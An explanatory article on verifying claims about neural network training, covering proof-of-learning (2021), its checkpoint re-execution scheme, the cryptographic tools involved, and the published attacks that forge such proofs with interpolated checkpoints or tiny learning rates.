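# Proof-of-learning and cryptographic attestation of neural network training runs

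## What a developer might have to prove, and the basic tools

Proof-of-learning and cryptographic attestation of training runs are methods for checking what a developer claims about a neural network that it keeps private. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, and training is the long computation that sets them. Developers of the largest models often publish neither the weights nor the training data, so outsiders have to trust the developer for much of what they know about how these models were made. Since 2021, researchers in machine learning, cryptography and computer security have tried to replace this trust with evidence, such as a log that someone else can re-run, a mathematical proof about hidden data, or a signed statement from a specially built processor.

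Take a developer with a finished but unreleased model. It makes four claims:

- The weights came out of a stated training procedure.
- Training used this data and did not use that data.
- Training took no more than a stated amount of computation.
- The model reached a stated score on a stated test.

Different people care about each of these. A developer whose model has been stolen may want to prove that it trained the model, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) notes that no mechanism for this exists in practice. Copyright holders and privacy regulators care about the data. Computation matters where rules depend on it, as in a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report training runs above 10^26 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). Test scores matter for safety rules. *Verifying International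 Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers states that allow a model to be widely deployed only after testing how much it would ease access to weapons of mass destruction. The paper borrows two terms from computer security, calling the party that makes a claim the prover and the party that checks it the verifier.

Reuel and colleagues use the term "assessment" for working out what data a model learned from. Verification is a narrower task. It starts with a given dataset and a given model and confirms or refutes the claim that the model was trained on that dataset, and an honest prover has good reason to help with this.

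### What an outsider can check today

An outsider can check almost nothing about an unreleased model. Once the developer opens a public interface, anyone can put the test questions to the model and count the right answers. The result is real evidence about the score, but it isn't conclusive. Developers often replace hosted models without notice, so the model behind the interface may not be the one in the claim. Baker and colleagues add that a dishonest developer might recognise a tester by their prompts or internet address and rig the answers, and that testing public products provides no information about models in private use. A high score may also mean only that the test questions were in the training data, so the score claim depends on the claim about the data.

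The main outside check on training data is membership inference, a family of statistical tests that use a model's outputs to estimate whether it was trained on a particular item. Some benchmark creators also put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files so that they can later search for it in training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, includes one, but Reuel and colleagues point out that this method fails if someone copies the tasks without the string. Both methods can provide evidence that a developer used certain data, but a negative result is weak evidence that it did not. Inspecting a dataset directly does not settle the question either, because the developer may have trained on a different one.

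Computation is harder still to judge from outside. Satellite images can help to find a data centre, but they don't show what its chips are computing. A developer who claims to have used no more than a certain amount of computing power is also claiming that there was no further use beyond it. Baker and colleagues therefore separate checking that declared uses of computing power were as declared from checking that there were no undeclared uses. Even a perfect record of one training run doesn't help with the second check.

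Developers have good reasons to refuse the most obvious form of verification, which is to hand over the weights, data and code and let the verifier repeat everything. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the training data may include personal or licensed material. Even small disclosures leak information. Reuel and colleagues cite work that recovered an internal dimension of a proprietary model using only the raw scores it gave to possible next words. The problem is worse between states. Baker and colleagues recall that verification in earlier arms control was politically workable only where it did not expose serious secrets.

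### One training step

Training repeats one small computation a great many times. The software draws a batch of examples from the data, runs the model on them and computes the loss, a single number for how wrong the outputs were. It then works out the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. The optimiser, the rule that updates the weights, moves each weight a little in the opposite direction. In the simplest version:

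W(t+1) = W(t) − η · gradient

Here W(t) is all the weights after t steps, and η, the learning rate, scales how far each step moves them. Suppose a model has one weight, w = 2, and outputs w times its input. The batch is a single example with input 1 and correct answer 5, and the loss is the squared error, (2 − 5)² = 9. The gradient is 2 · (2 − 5) = −6. With η = 0.1, the new weight is 2 + 0.6 = 2.6, and the loss on that example falls to 5.76.

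Large models have billions of weights, and their optimisers usually also keep running averages of past gradients. From time to time during training, the software saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights. Resuming training exactly from a checkpoint also requires the optimiser's averages.

Training can be checked because anyone who holds W(t), the batch, the code and the settings can compute W(t+1) independently. The procedure claim concerns the update rule and its settings, and the data claim concerns the sequence of batches. The amount of computation follows from the size of the model and the amount of data it processed. The score depends only on the final weights. However, the final weights do not determine the path that led to them, and a developer could take someone else's trained model, call it W(0), and record a few genuine training steps from there.

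### Commitments and Merkle roots

Commitments prevent a developer from waiting until it is asked for evidence and then making it up. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, commonly 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to find two files with the same string. A developer can commit to its model's weights by publishing their hash. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how cryptographic tools and AI combine, explains that the hash binds the developer to one set of weights without revealing them, and that later proofs can refer to it. An outsider could still identify a guessable file by hashing candidates until one matches, so practical commitments include a secret random number in what is hashed.

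For a dataset the developer may want to open one document out of billions and keep the rest closed. A tree of hashes, which Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s, makes this cheap. Take four documents A, B, C and D, and write H for the hash function:

- a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C), d = H(D)
- p = H(a, b) and q = H(c, d)
- root = H(p, q)

The developer publishes only the root. To show later that C was in the set, it hands over C, d and p. The verifier computes c from C, then q from c and d, then the root from p and q, and checks that it matches the published value. It never sees A, B or D. With four documents, the proof needs two extra hashes. With a billion, it needs thirty, which take up less than a kilobyte.

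Proving that a document was not in the training data is harder. If the developer sorts the hashes before building the tree, and can prove that it did, it can then show that two hashes are adjacent in the tree and that the disputed document's hash would have to fall between them. This rules out only exact copies. Changing one comma produces an unrelated hash, so a copyright holder would learn little from the proof.

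A root also doesn't show that the weights were trained on the committed data, because a developer can commit to a clean dataset and then train on another. Showing this requires evidence about the training computation.

### Proofs about hidden data

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) extended the idea of a proof from a text that a reader checks line by line to an interactive proof, in which a verifier asks a prover random questions and judges the answers. If the statement is true, an honest prover almost always convinces the verifier. If it is false, no prover, however powerful or dishonest, can convince the verifier except with a very small probability. This second condition is called soundness. The probability depends only on the verifier's own coin tosses, so the verifier does not need to trust anything about the prover's machine.

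One of their examples works with small numbers. Take remainders after division by 15, and ignore numbers that share a factor with 15. The squares of the others leave only the remainders 1 and 4. The prover claims that 2 is not such a square. The verifier picks a random number, squares it and secretly flips a coin. On heads it sends the square, and on tails it sends twice the square. Heads gives 1 or 4 and tails gives 2 or 8, so a prover who can recognise squares names the coin every time. Now let the prover make the same claim about 4, falsely, with the verifier multiplying by 4 on tails. Heads and tails both give 1 or 4, equally often, and the prover can only guess. After 20 rounds the false claim survives with a probability of about one in a million. (Anyone can recognise squares for 15. For a very large number whose factors are secret, cryptographers believe that it is infeasible.)

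In this exchange the verifier receives only the results of its own coin tosses, which it already knew. The journal version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), defines zero-knowledge proofs as those that "convey no additional knowledge other than the correctness of the proposition in question". The simple protocol meets this standard only if the verifier follows it. A verifier that sends numbers of its own choosing learns which of them are squares, and the 1985 paper has a more elaborate protocol to prevent this.

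Thaler's book-length survey *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2023) distinguishes proofs from arguments. In an argument, convincing proofs of false statements exist, but finding one would take an impractical amount of computation, such as breaking a cipher. Most modern systems that practitioners call zero-knowledge proofs are arguments. Most also need no conversation between prover and verifier. The prover derives the random questions from a hash of its own messages and publishes a single file that anyone can check.

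A proof is succinct if it is short and takes much less work to check than the computation it covers. Succinctness is separate from zero knowledge, so a short proof about a secret model may still leak information about its weights. Allen and colleagues complain that people in the blockchain industry often label proofs "zk" when they are merely short. The verifier of a large training run needs a succinct proof because repeating the run would cost too much, and the proof must also be zero-knowledge because the developer will not reveal the weights.

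Any given string is probably the hash of some file, so proving that suitable weights exist for a commitment would establish almost nothing. The developer has to prove that it knows those weights, and Thaler treats such proofs of knowledge as a stronger requirement.

The prover does most of the work. Thaler recalls that naive implementations of the early theory would have taken trillions of years to prove even very short computations. A decade of work made general-purpose proofs usable, though producing them still takes a lot of computation. A proof guarantees only that a given program produced a given output from a given input, which Allen and colleagues write as Output = Program(Input). A sound proof that committed weights came from committed data therefore does not show where that data came from or whether the developer described it honestly.

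### Why two honest runs give different weights

Compared with all this, re-running the training looks simple. The difficulty lies in how chips add. They store most numbers in training in floating-point form, with a fixed count of significant digits and an exponent. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, and around 10^8 this leaves neighbouring numbers 8 apart. The sum 10^8 + 1 therefore rounds back to 10^8, with this result:

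(10^8 + 1) − 10^8 = 0

(10^8 − 10^8) + 1 = 1

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. A training step adds up enormous numbers of products, and a graphics processor (GPU) divides each long sum among many threads and then combines the partial sums. Parallel chips don't add in a fixed order unless the programmer forces them to. In some operations, each thread adds its share to the total whenever it finishes, so the order can change between runs on the same chip.

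Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) isolated this effect in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*. They trained a small network 1,000 times on a graph of 2,708 scientific papers, with identical inputs and a single operation whose order of addition could vary. All 1,000 runs ended with different weights but similar losses. Forcing a fixed order raised the training time from 0.18 to 0.48 seconds. Other kinds of network would probably not slow down as much, since graph networks use the operation heavily. For plain parallel sums on Nvidia chips, a fixed order slowed the calculation by between almost nothing and about 8 per cent.

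Switching to a different model of chip adds more variation. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) attributes this partly to GPUs having different numbers and sizes of compute units, which leads software to split the same multiplication differently on each. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven test multiplications through Nvidia's standard library on three generations of its chips, and none gave the same bits on all three. Where two chips disagreed, at least 88 per cent of the output numbers differed, although by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale. The researchers studied running finished models, but training relies on the same kind of multiplication.

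These small differences can grow because each training step starts from the result of the one before. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit in the starting weights leads to a vastly different final model.

A verifier that repeats an honest run from the beginning may therefore finish with quite different weights, so a mismatch does not prove that the developer cheated. The verifier can instead re-run short stretches and accept small differences, but a dishonest developer can then deviate by the same amount without being caught. Alternatively, both sides can fix the order of every addition and require identical bits, which makes the computation somewhat slower. Most zero-knowledge systems avoid the issue by using fixed-point arithmetic, in which numbers are scaled integers and sums come out the same in any order. If the model was trained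 in floating point, though, such a proof covers a slightly different computation from the one that produced the model.

### What to trust instead of the developer

No method removes trust altogether. With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier must trust that certain mathematical problems are too hard for anyone to solve and that the software implementing the proof is correct. The developer doesn't have to reveal the weights to outsiders, but must do extra computation to produce the proof.

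In re-execution, the verifier relies on a second computer and the people who run it. Proof-of-learning, a 2021 scheme, uses this approach. The developer logs checkpoints during training, and the verifier repeats some of the intervals between them. The second computer has to hold the weights and data in usable form, so their secrecy depends on its operator. Reuel and colleagues describe a proposal for a neutral cluster that both sides trust, and they list building a trustworthy enough cluster among the unsolved problems.

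Another tool is the trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can sign a statement of what code it ran. The verifier has to trust the manufacturer and trust that nobody has tampered with the machine. Allen and colleagues stress that these designs guard against software attacks and were never meant to withstand someone with physical access. In a training run, that person is often the prover or a cloud company that the prover pays.

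## Proof-of-learning: checkpoints logged and re-run (2021)

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues wanted to let a developer prove that it had done the work of training a particular model. They considered two situations. In the first, someone steals a model, and a court or other arbiter must decide between two parties who both claim to have trained it. In the second, a developer spreads its training over other people's computers, some of which return wrong results because they are faulty or because their owners want to disrupt the run. In this case, each worker is a prover and the developer is the verifier.

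Owners could already watermark a model by training it to give unusual answers to certain secret inputs, but this changes the training, and attackers have found ways to remove watermarks. Jia and colleagues instead looked for evidence produced by ordinary training. They drew on proof-of-work, the technique behind Bitcoin, which uses puzzles that take a lot of computation to solve but very little to check. Training a network also takes a lot of computation, so a record of the training might show that someone did the work.

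They chose re-execution over cryptographic proof for practical reasons. The cryptographic systems of the time mostly covered the running of finished models, and they required changes to the algorithm. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, a later paper from largely the same group, explain that training is difficult to express in a form that allows efficient cryptographic proofs. The 2021 scheme gave up rigorous guarantees in exchange for working on deep networks. It leaves the model and the training algorithm alone and adds only logging. Its security goal is a pair of inequalities between average costs:

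cost of verifying ≤ cost of training ≤ cost of forging

### What the prover records

The proof is a tuple (W, I, H, A) of four lists, indexed by training step:

- W holds the model's weights.
- I holds the batch indices, which identify the training examples used at each step.
- H holds signatures of those examples, in practice hashes.
- A holds auxiliary information such as the learning rate, the optimiser, the loss and the model's architecture.

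The indices, hashes and settings take up little space, so the prover logs them at every step. The weights take up much more, so it saves them only every k steps, where k is the checkpoint interval. The prover then encrypts the proof so that only the verifier can read it, and signs and publishes it with a timestamp so that a thief can't copy it and claim to have published it first.

The training data can stay private until a dispute arises. The prover then reveals the batches that the verifier asks for, and the verifier compares them with the published hashes. The hashes commit the prover to its data, so the prover cannot later search for batches that happen to fit its checkpoints. Jia and colleagues also considered saving space by publishing only hashes of the checkpoints, linked as in a Merkle tree. They rejected this because the verifier's recomputed weights would differ slightly from the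 prover's, so the hashes would not match.

### How the verifier checks it

The verifier checks the prover's signature, decrypts the proof and examines the starting weights. It then works through the run one epoch at a time, an epoch being one full pass through the training data:

1. It measures the distance between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and picks the Q pairs that are furthest apart.
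2. For each pair, it loads the earlier checkpoint W(t), obtains the batches for the next k steps and checks their hashes.
3. It runs those k steps itself and arrives at its own weights, W'(t+k).
4. It computes the reproduction error, d(W(t+k), W'(t+k)), and rejects the whole proof if this exceeds the tolerance δ.

The distance d can be the ordinary Euclidean one, the square root of the summed squared differences between the weights.

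Checking the starting weights guards against a thief who claims that a stolen model's weights came from a lucky random draw. Developers normally draw a new model's weights at random from a standard distribution. The verifier therefore applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each layer, measuring the largest gap between the distribution of the actual weights and the claimed one. In the two networks that Jia and colleagues trained, at least one layer failed the test after an average of seven training steps in one network and a single step in the other, when the models were still barely better than random guessing.

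Many developers start from an existing model instead, and such a model would always fail this test. The prover must then supply an earlier proof for the starting weights, and that proof may depend on an even earlier one. Each additional proof lowers the chance that an honest prover passes. If each proof in a chain of ten has a 95 per cent chance of acceptance, the whole chain has about a 60 per cent chance.

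Checking only the largest updates saves work, and the scheme's inventors thought it would also catch forgers. Honest training moves in small steps because large ones tend to overshoot. Someone who splices a stolen model onto an unrelated training run has to jump from one set of weights to the other, and this jump should be among the largest updates in the log. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), a shorter account of the scheme, reports that checking the largest one or two updates per epoch was enough to catch the forgeries tested.

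### Setting the tolerance

The tolerance has to be larger than the error that chips introduce into an honest re-run, or the verifier will reject honest provers. It also has to be far smaller than the distance between two models that have nothing to do with each other. To measure this second distance, called d_ref, the verifier trains the same architecture twice on the same data, with different starting weights and a different order of batches, and compares the results. The condition is:

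largest reproduction error < δ ≪ d_ref

Jia and colleagues tested this on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and the larger ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each dataset has 50,000 small training images, sorted into 10 classes in CIFAR-10 and 100 in CIFAR-100. Each run took 78,000 steps (200 epochs of 390 steps). The Euclidean d_ref was about 71 for ResNet-20 and 58 for ResNet-50. Fang and colleagues later obtained almost the same values and noted that these distances are about as large as the weights themselves, which have Euclidean lengths of 55 and 45.

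The researchers then repeated their own runs with the same starting weights and batches. The table gives the largest reproduction error as a fraction of d_ref.

| What the verifier repeats | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| The whole run | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| The whole run, with deterministic operations | 0.569 | 0.816 |

Repeating the full ResNet-20 run produced a model almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be, but repeating single steps gave closely matching results. Deterministic operations, a software setting that removes some of the randomness, helped one network but not the other. They also slowed training considerably and reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point.

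In practice the group set δ at about one hundredth of d_ref. This is well above the error of a single step, but the error grows with k, so the tolerance must grow too. The group argues that a prover needs to save no more than one checkpoint per epoch, which many developers do anyway, because on CIFAR-10 the error at this interval stayed below that of the deterministic full run. That run's error was 0.569, so this result alone doesn't show that such sparse checkpoints would pass with a tolerance of 0.01.

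A tolerance also accepts differences that don't come from the normal variation between honest runs. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that the distance reduces a huge number of weights to a single number, so many different checkpoints can fall below the threshold.

### Storage and checking costs

Write E for the number of epochs, S for the steps in each and |W| for the size of one checkpoint. The prover stores E·S/k checkpoints, and the proof takes up (E·S/k)·|W|. The verifier re-runs Q·k of the S steps in each epoch, a fraction Qk/S of the training. Saving less often reduces storage but makes each check longer. With one checkpoint per epoch, k equals S, and checking one interval per epoch means repeating the entire run. With ten checkpoints per epoch, the prover in these experiments would store 2,000 of them and the verifier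 would repeat a tenth of the training. In general:

number of checkpoints × fraction re-run = Q · E

Spot checks can also reveal much of the dataset to the verifier, because the order of the examples changes every epoch and the verifier sees different ones each time. Jia and colleagues give the expected share of the dataset that it sees as 1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E. If the verifier checks one step in each of 200 epochs, about a quarter of one per cent of the training, it sees 40 per cent of the data. If it checks a tenth of the training, it sees practically all of the data. They list this as a limitation and suggest running the check under encryption, which would add overhead.

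For image classifiers of this size, storage is a nuisance. Take instead a language model with 405 billion weights, stored at 2 bytes each:

405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 GB per checkpoint

810 GB × 10,000 checkpoints = 8.1 PB

A petabyte (PB) is a million gigabytes. The 2021 paper suggests halving the storage by saving weights at 16 bits instead of 32, which the 2-byte figure already assumes. That figure excludes the optimiser's running averages, which the verifier also needs. If the optimiser keeps two averages per weight at 4 bytes each, they add 3.24 TB per checkpoint and raise the total to about 40 PB.

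The rule for choosing updates also works poorly for such a model. Developers of large language models typically train on most of their data only once or a few times. If the run is a single epoch, checking the five largest updates per epoch means checking five intervals out of 10,000. To re-run 1 per cent of the training, a verifier would have to repeat 100 intervals and would need a cluster large enough to train the model.

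### Why forging was supposed to be expensive

The scheme assumes a well-informed attacker who has the final weights, the architecture, the training settings and the full dataset, and may even alter the data. The attacker lacks the original starting weights, the order of the batches and the chip noise of the original run. Anyone can retrain the model at full cost and log the process, but that gains them nothing. A forgery has to be cheaper, and Jia and colleagues define four kinds of spoof:

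- **Retraining-based:** the attacker recreates the original proof exactly.
- **Stochastic:** the attacker builds a different proof that is nevertheless valid and ends in the stolen weights.
- **Structurally correct:** the attacker builds an invalid proof that passes anyway, for instance because the verifier checks only some of the steps.
- **Distillation-based:** the attacker modifies the stolen model without hurting its performance and builds a valid proof for the modified version.

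Their case against exact copies rests on noise. They write a training step as

W(t+1) = W(t) − η · gradient + z(t)

where z(t) is the small random error from chips and low-level software, and assume that these errors are independent and follow the same distribution at every step. Entropy measures how much information it takes to say which of the possible outcomes occurred. Under this assumption each step adds the same amount, so the entropy of the whole run grows in proportion to its length, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially. If the noise contributed just one bit per step, a run of 78,000 steps would have 2^78,000 possible paths. An attacker has practically no chance of hitting the original one.

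But an attacker can use any path, not just the original, that leads from acceptable starting weights to the stolen ones and passes the checks. One way to look for such a path is to run training backwards. In the one-weight example from the previous section, each step turned w into 0.8w + 1, so 2 became 2.6. Reversing that step is easy, since (2.6 − 1)/0.8 = 2. A deep network has no such formula, so the attacker has to guess the previous weights, compute the gradient there, see where the step leads and adjust the guess. Every guess takes at least as much computation as a training step, so going back T steps takes at least as much as going forward T steps.

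"Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice" also proves that the backward process has at least as much entropy as the forward one, because several earlier states may lead to the same weights. This makes the original path harder to recover, but it doesn't make an acceptable path harder to find, and if anything suggests that there are more of them.

An attacker could still save work by going back in fewer, larger steps. To test this, Jia and colleagues inverted 50 training steps of LeNet5, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, and repeated the experiment 35 times. At learning rates above 0.0001, the reproduction error rose quickly after a few steps. The inversions also needed at least ten times as many gradient computations as training did. On the ResNets, inverting 50 steps gave errors of 0.048 and 0.016 of d_ref, both above a tolerance of 0.01, though the second not by much.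 The weights reached by inversion also failed the test for random starting weights.

The researchers then tried splicing two genuine logs, one from the start of training a new model from random weights and one from training a stolen model for an extra epoch. The jump between them was about as large as d_ref and much larger than any honest update, so checking the largest update in each epoch would expose it. Checking the same number of steps at random would find it with probability 1 in 390. Another attack adds a term to the loss that pulls the weights towards those of the stolen model. The verifier can reject this because the training rule then contains the final weights, which an honest developer could not have had in advance.

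The paper concedes that an attacker who knows Q can get around the selection rule by taking Q genuine steps with a very high learning rate in each epoch. These steps produce the largest updates, so the verifier checks them, finds them valid, and never looks at the rest. As countermeasures, the paper suggests a larger Q, some random checks, or tests of the model's accuracy during training, since such large steps would probably ruin that accuracy.

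### What was proved and what was assumed

Both entropy results are theorems, but they depend on the assumption about noise, which Fang and colleagues call oversimplified. They also require noise to be present. With bit-exact arithmetic, z(t) would be zero and the first theorem would give no growth in entropy. An honest developer's only secrets would then be its starting weights, batch order and other random choices.

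The 2021 paper conjectures that inverting training takes at least as much computation as training. The conjecture covers only numerical methods that solve for the previous weights, and the paper gives no minimum amount of computation for forgery in general. Fang and colleagues state that the original work had no formal security analysis of its verification procedure, and they identify three assumptions that such an analysis would need.

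The first assumption is reproducibility, meaning that the error of every honest step stays within some bound δ. The experiments support this for two small networks, but they do not show that one fixed δ is tight enough throughout a run to reject forgeries. The second is representativeness, meaning that if the checked updates are valid, all the others are too. Jia and colleagues offered an intuition about large jumps and a test against one kind of splice, but their remark about high learning rates shows how this assumption can fail.

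The security argument depends mostly on the third assumption, that nobody who has the data and the final weights can produce a valid proof with less computation, on average, than honest training takes. Fang and colleagues trace this to an open problem in deep learning theory, whether knowing the final weights makes it easier to find a training path to them. In the 2021 experiments, a few specific forgery methods failed, but by 2022 other researchers had found forgeries that took less computation and passed verification. These exploited the verifier's tolerance for error rather than following a valid training path.

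Even if all three assumptions held, the proof would cover only one exact set of weights. Someone who trains a new model to imitate the original's answers can log that training honestly and obtain a valid proof. Jia and colleagues accept that their scheme cannot connect such an imitation to its source. If the imitator claimed to own the original model, its developer could still use the original timestamped proof to contest the claim.

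## How false proofs of learning were made (2021–2024)

The first working forgeries appeared in the same year as the scheme. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, kept the assumptions of Jia and colleagues, under which the attacker has the stolen final weights and the training data and may alter the data. An adversarial example is an image with small, computed changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues adapted this technique to compute changes to a training batch that make it produce a weight update the attacker has chosen.

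### One jump to the stolen weights

In their Attack 1, the attacker trains a new model honestly for far fewer steps than the original run, then tries to cover the remaining distance in a single step. It takes a batch of images X, adds noise R and adjusts the noise to minimise:

distance(W − η · gradient on (X + R), stolen weights) + size of R

The attacker stops once the first term falls below the tolerance δ. The second term keeps the images looking normal. Each adjustment requires a second derivative because the attacker has to know how the gradient changes with the pixels.

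This attack failed. On CIFAR-10, the spoof and the honest proof each took about 4,600 seconds to make, but the spoof's reproduction error was 0.28 times d_ref (the distance between two unrelated models), against 0.03 for the honest proof. Zhang and colleagues call the attack a strawman. Fang and colleagues couldn't get their own implementation to converge either. They write that the original group never evaluated the attack, but the 2022 version of the Zhang paper does give these figures.

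Fang and colleagues attribute the failure to an image having far fewer numbers than a model update. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255, while an update to ResNet-20 consists of about 270,000 continuous values, so changing the image can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible updates. This argument is weaker for ResNet-20 because the attacker can alter a whole batch, and 128 images contain 393,216 numbers. ResNet-50 has more than 20 million weights, so even a batch of that size has far fewer numbers than an update.

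### Checkpoints too close together to fail

In Attack 2, the attacker invents checkpoints so close together that the verifier can't distinguish the right update from no update. The attacker therefore doesn't try to produce the right update.

Suppose that the starting weights and the stolen weights are 50 units apart and that the tolerance δ is 1. The attacker places 50 invented checkpoints along a straight line between them, which makes 51 equal gaps of about 0.98, and supplies training data that hardly move the weights. The verifier loads one checkpoint, runs the k training steps and gets almost the same weights back. It then compares them with the next checkpoint, which is about 0.98 away and therefore within the tolerance. All 51 intervals pass, although training on the logged data could not have moved the model from the starting weights to the stolen ones.

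The starting weights still have to look random. The attacker draws them from the required distribution and then rearranges them so that the largest drawn value goes where the stolen model has its largest weight, the second largest goes where it has its second largest, and so on. If the stolen weights are (0.3, −0.2, 0.1) and the draw is (−0.1, 0.25, 0.05), the two are 0.60 apart. Rearranging the draw to (0.25, −0.1, 0.05) reduces the distance to 0.12. A test that checks only the distribution of the values can't detect the rearrangement.

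The attacker again adds noise to real images to make data that barely change the weights, now by bringing the gradient close to zero. This is much easier than aiming for a particular update, because training software is already designed to lower the loss. On CIFAR-10, at most 20 rounds of adjustment reduced the average loss from 0.43 to 0.04 and the squared length of the gradient from 61 to 0.12. The altered images looked the same as the originals. Hashing the data does not prevent this attack, because the attacker can alter the images before computing the hashes.

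Attack 3 is a faster variant that adjusts all the batches in an interval together. Zhang and colleagues tested both attacks on the two image classifiers from the 2021 paper and on a ResNet-18 trained on 13,000 pictures from ten classes of ImageNet, a larger image collection. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and counted a spoof as successful if it had smaller errors than an honest proof and took less time to make. The table shows how many training steps a successful spoof could claim.

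| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the honest run | 78,000 | 78,000 | 20,200 |
| Attack 2 | 1,000–4,000 | 1,300–1,700 | 500–3,000 |
| Attack 3 | 1,000–6,000 | 1,500–4,000 | 500–18,000 |

Too few steps leave the log with too few checkpoints, spaced too far apart, while too many make altering the images slower than training the model. The researchers conclude that the verifier can't catch the attacks by requiring a minimum number of steps. This is true for the ImageNet subset, where a spoof could be almost as long as the honest run, but on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 a minimum of 10,000 steps would have stopped every successful spoof in the table.

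Other obvious defences did worse. Comparing the attacker's dataset with the prover's would not expose the copy, because the attacks succeeded even when the two used images from different halves of CIFAR-10. An attacker using the weakest of four GPU models could still finish before a prover using the strongest. Checking that accuracy rises as expected during the run can also fail, because the attacker can disturb the invented checkpoints just enough to imitate the usual curve.

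### A learning rate close to zero

Fang and colleagues agreed that the scheme was broken but thought that Zhang and colleagues had tested a weakened version of it. On CIFAR-100, Attack 2 used k = 100 and δ = 0.1, so after 100 steps the verifier's model may differ from the logged one by up to a tenth of d_ref. When Fang and colleagues reduced both values tenfold, the attack no longer converged. Gradients are hard to reduce to exactly zero, partly because software adds small constants to some calculations for numerical stability, and the remaining gradient can exceed a tight tolerance. A verifier could therefore stop the attack by requiring frequent checkpoints.

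They then found a much simpler way to keep the weights still. A training step moves the weights by the learning rate times the gradient, and the prover reports its own learning rate. In their infinitesimal update attack, the attacker interpolates the checkpoints as before and reports a learning rate so small that k steps together move the weights by far less than δ, whatever the gradient. The data can therefore be random. In the example with gaps of 0.98, if the gradient has length 10 and the attacker reports a learning rate of 0.000001, a hundred steps move the weights by at most 0.001, and the verifier measures an error between 0.979 and 0.981.

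This attack doesn't depend on k. If the verifier requires more checkpoints and a smaller tolerance, the attacker places more points on the line. In tests on the two CIFAR models with δ at 0.008, the spoofs passed even when the verifier checked every update.

The attack also takes almost no computation. Fang and colleagues measure computation in forward passes, each of which is one run of the model on a batch. A training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes. The next table compares the computation needed for one interval of 100 steps, assuming ten rounds of adjustment for the altered images, with both groups' formulas converted to forward passes.

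| | Formula of Zhang and colleagues | Formula of Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Honest training | 300 | 300 |
| Attack 2 | 9,300 | 43,100 |
| Attack 3 | 93 | 431 |
| Infinitesimal updates | – | 1 |

The infinitesimal update attack takes at most 1/300 of the computation of honest training. This bound overstates the attack's computation, because interpolation takes about one operation per weight, while a forward pass over a whole batch takes many more.

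### Hiding behind the largest updates

The second attack by Fang and colleagues exploits the rule that the verifier checks only the Q largest updates in each epoch. Jia and colleagues had already conceded that a few genuine steps with a very high learning rate might draw the verifier's attention away from everything else. Fang and colleagues turned this into a complete recipe, the blindfold top-Q attack:

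1. Interpolate between random starting weights and the stolen weights, with one checkpoint for each epoch.
2. From each of these checkpoints, take enough genuine training steps with a large learning rate to fill Q intervals, and record how far each interval moved the weights.
3. Interpolate from there to the next epoch's checkpoint, keeping every gap smaller than the genuine updates.

With Q set to 5, the verifier picked the five genuine updates in every epoch and found nothing wrong. If an epoch has 390 steps and the prover saves every one, the attacker does about 1.3 per cent of the honest training, plus the interpolation.

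The attacker must know Q, because a verifier that checked a sixth update would find an invented one. Random selection would also work well against this spoof when used alone, since 385 of the 390 updates in each epoch are invented. It would not help against infinitesimal updates, which pass no matter which ones the verifier checks. The tolerance is therefore the more serious of the two weaknesses.

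### What the two groups still dispute

The table's estimates of the computation needed for Attack 2 conflict. Zhang and colleagues count each round of adjustment as three gradient computations. Fang and colleagues timed Zhang and colleagues' released code and found that the second derivative alone took more than 20 times as long as a gradient. An honest run of 78,000 steps takes as much computation as 234,000 forward passes. Attack 2 takes less than this for up to about 2,500 claimed steps by Zhang and colleagues' count, but only up to about 540 by Fang and colleagues' measurement. Yet in the timings that Zhang and colleagues published for CIFAR-10, the attack took less time than honest training for up to 4,000 claimed steps. Neither paper reconciles these figures.

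The low figure for Attack 3 is also doubtful because the formula counts a gradient over 100 batches as a single computation, when the chip still has to process all 100. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured smaller savings than the formula predicts, and they attribute the difference to a lack of memory.

The groups also disagree about what counts as a fair test. Fang and colleagues argue that the verifier should choose k and needn't reveal δ, so an attack shouldn't rely on k = 100. However, Jia and colleagues had themselves suggested saving one checkpoint per epoch, which on these datasets means k = 390. Fang and colleagues' own attacks assume that the attacker knows δ and Q. Their graphs show a reimplemented Attack 2 passing on both datasets with δ at 0.008, which seems inconsistent with their claim that the attack is fragile.

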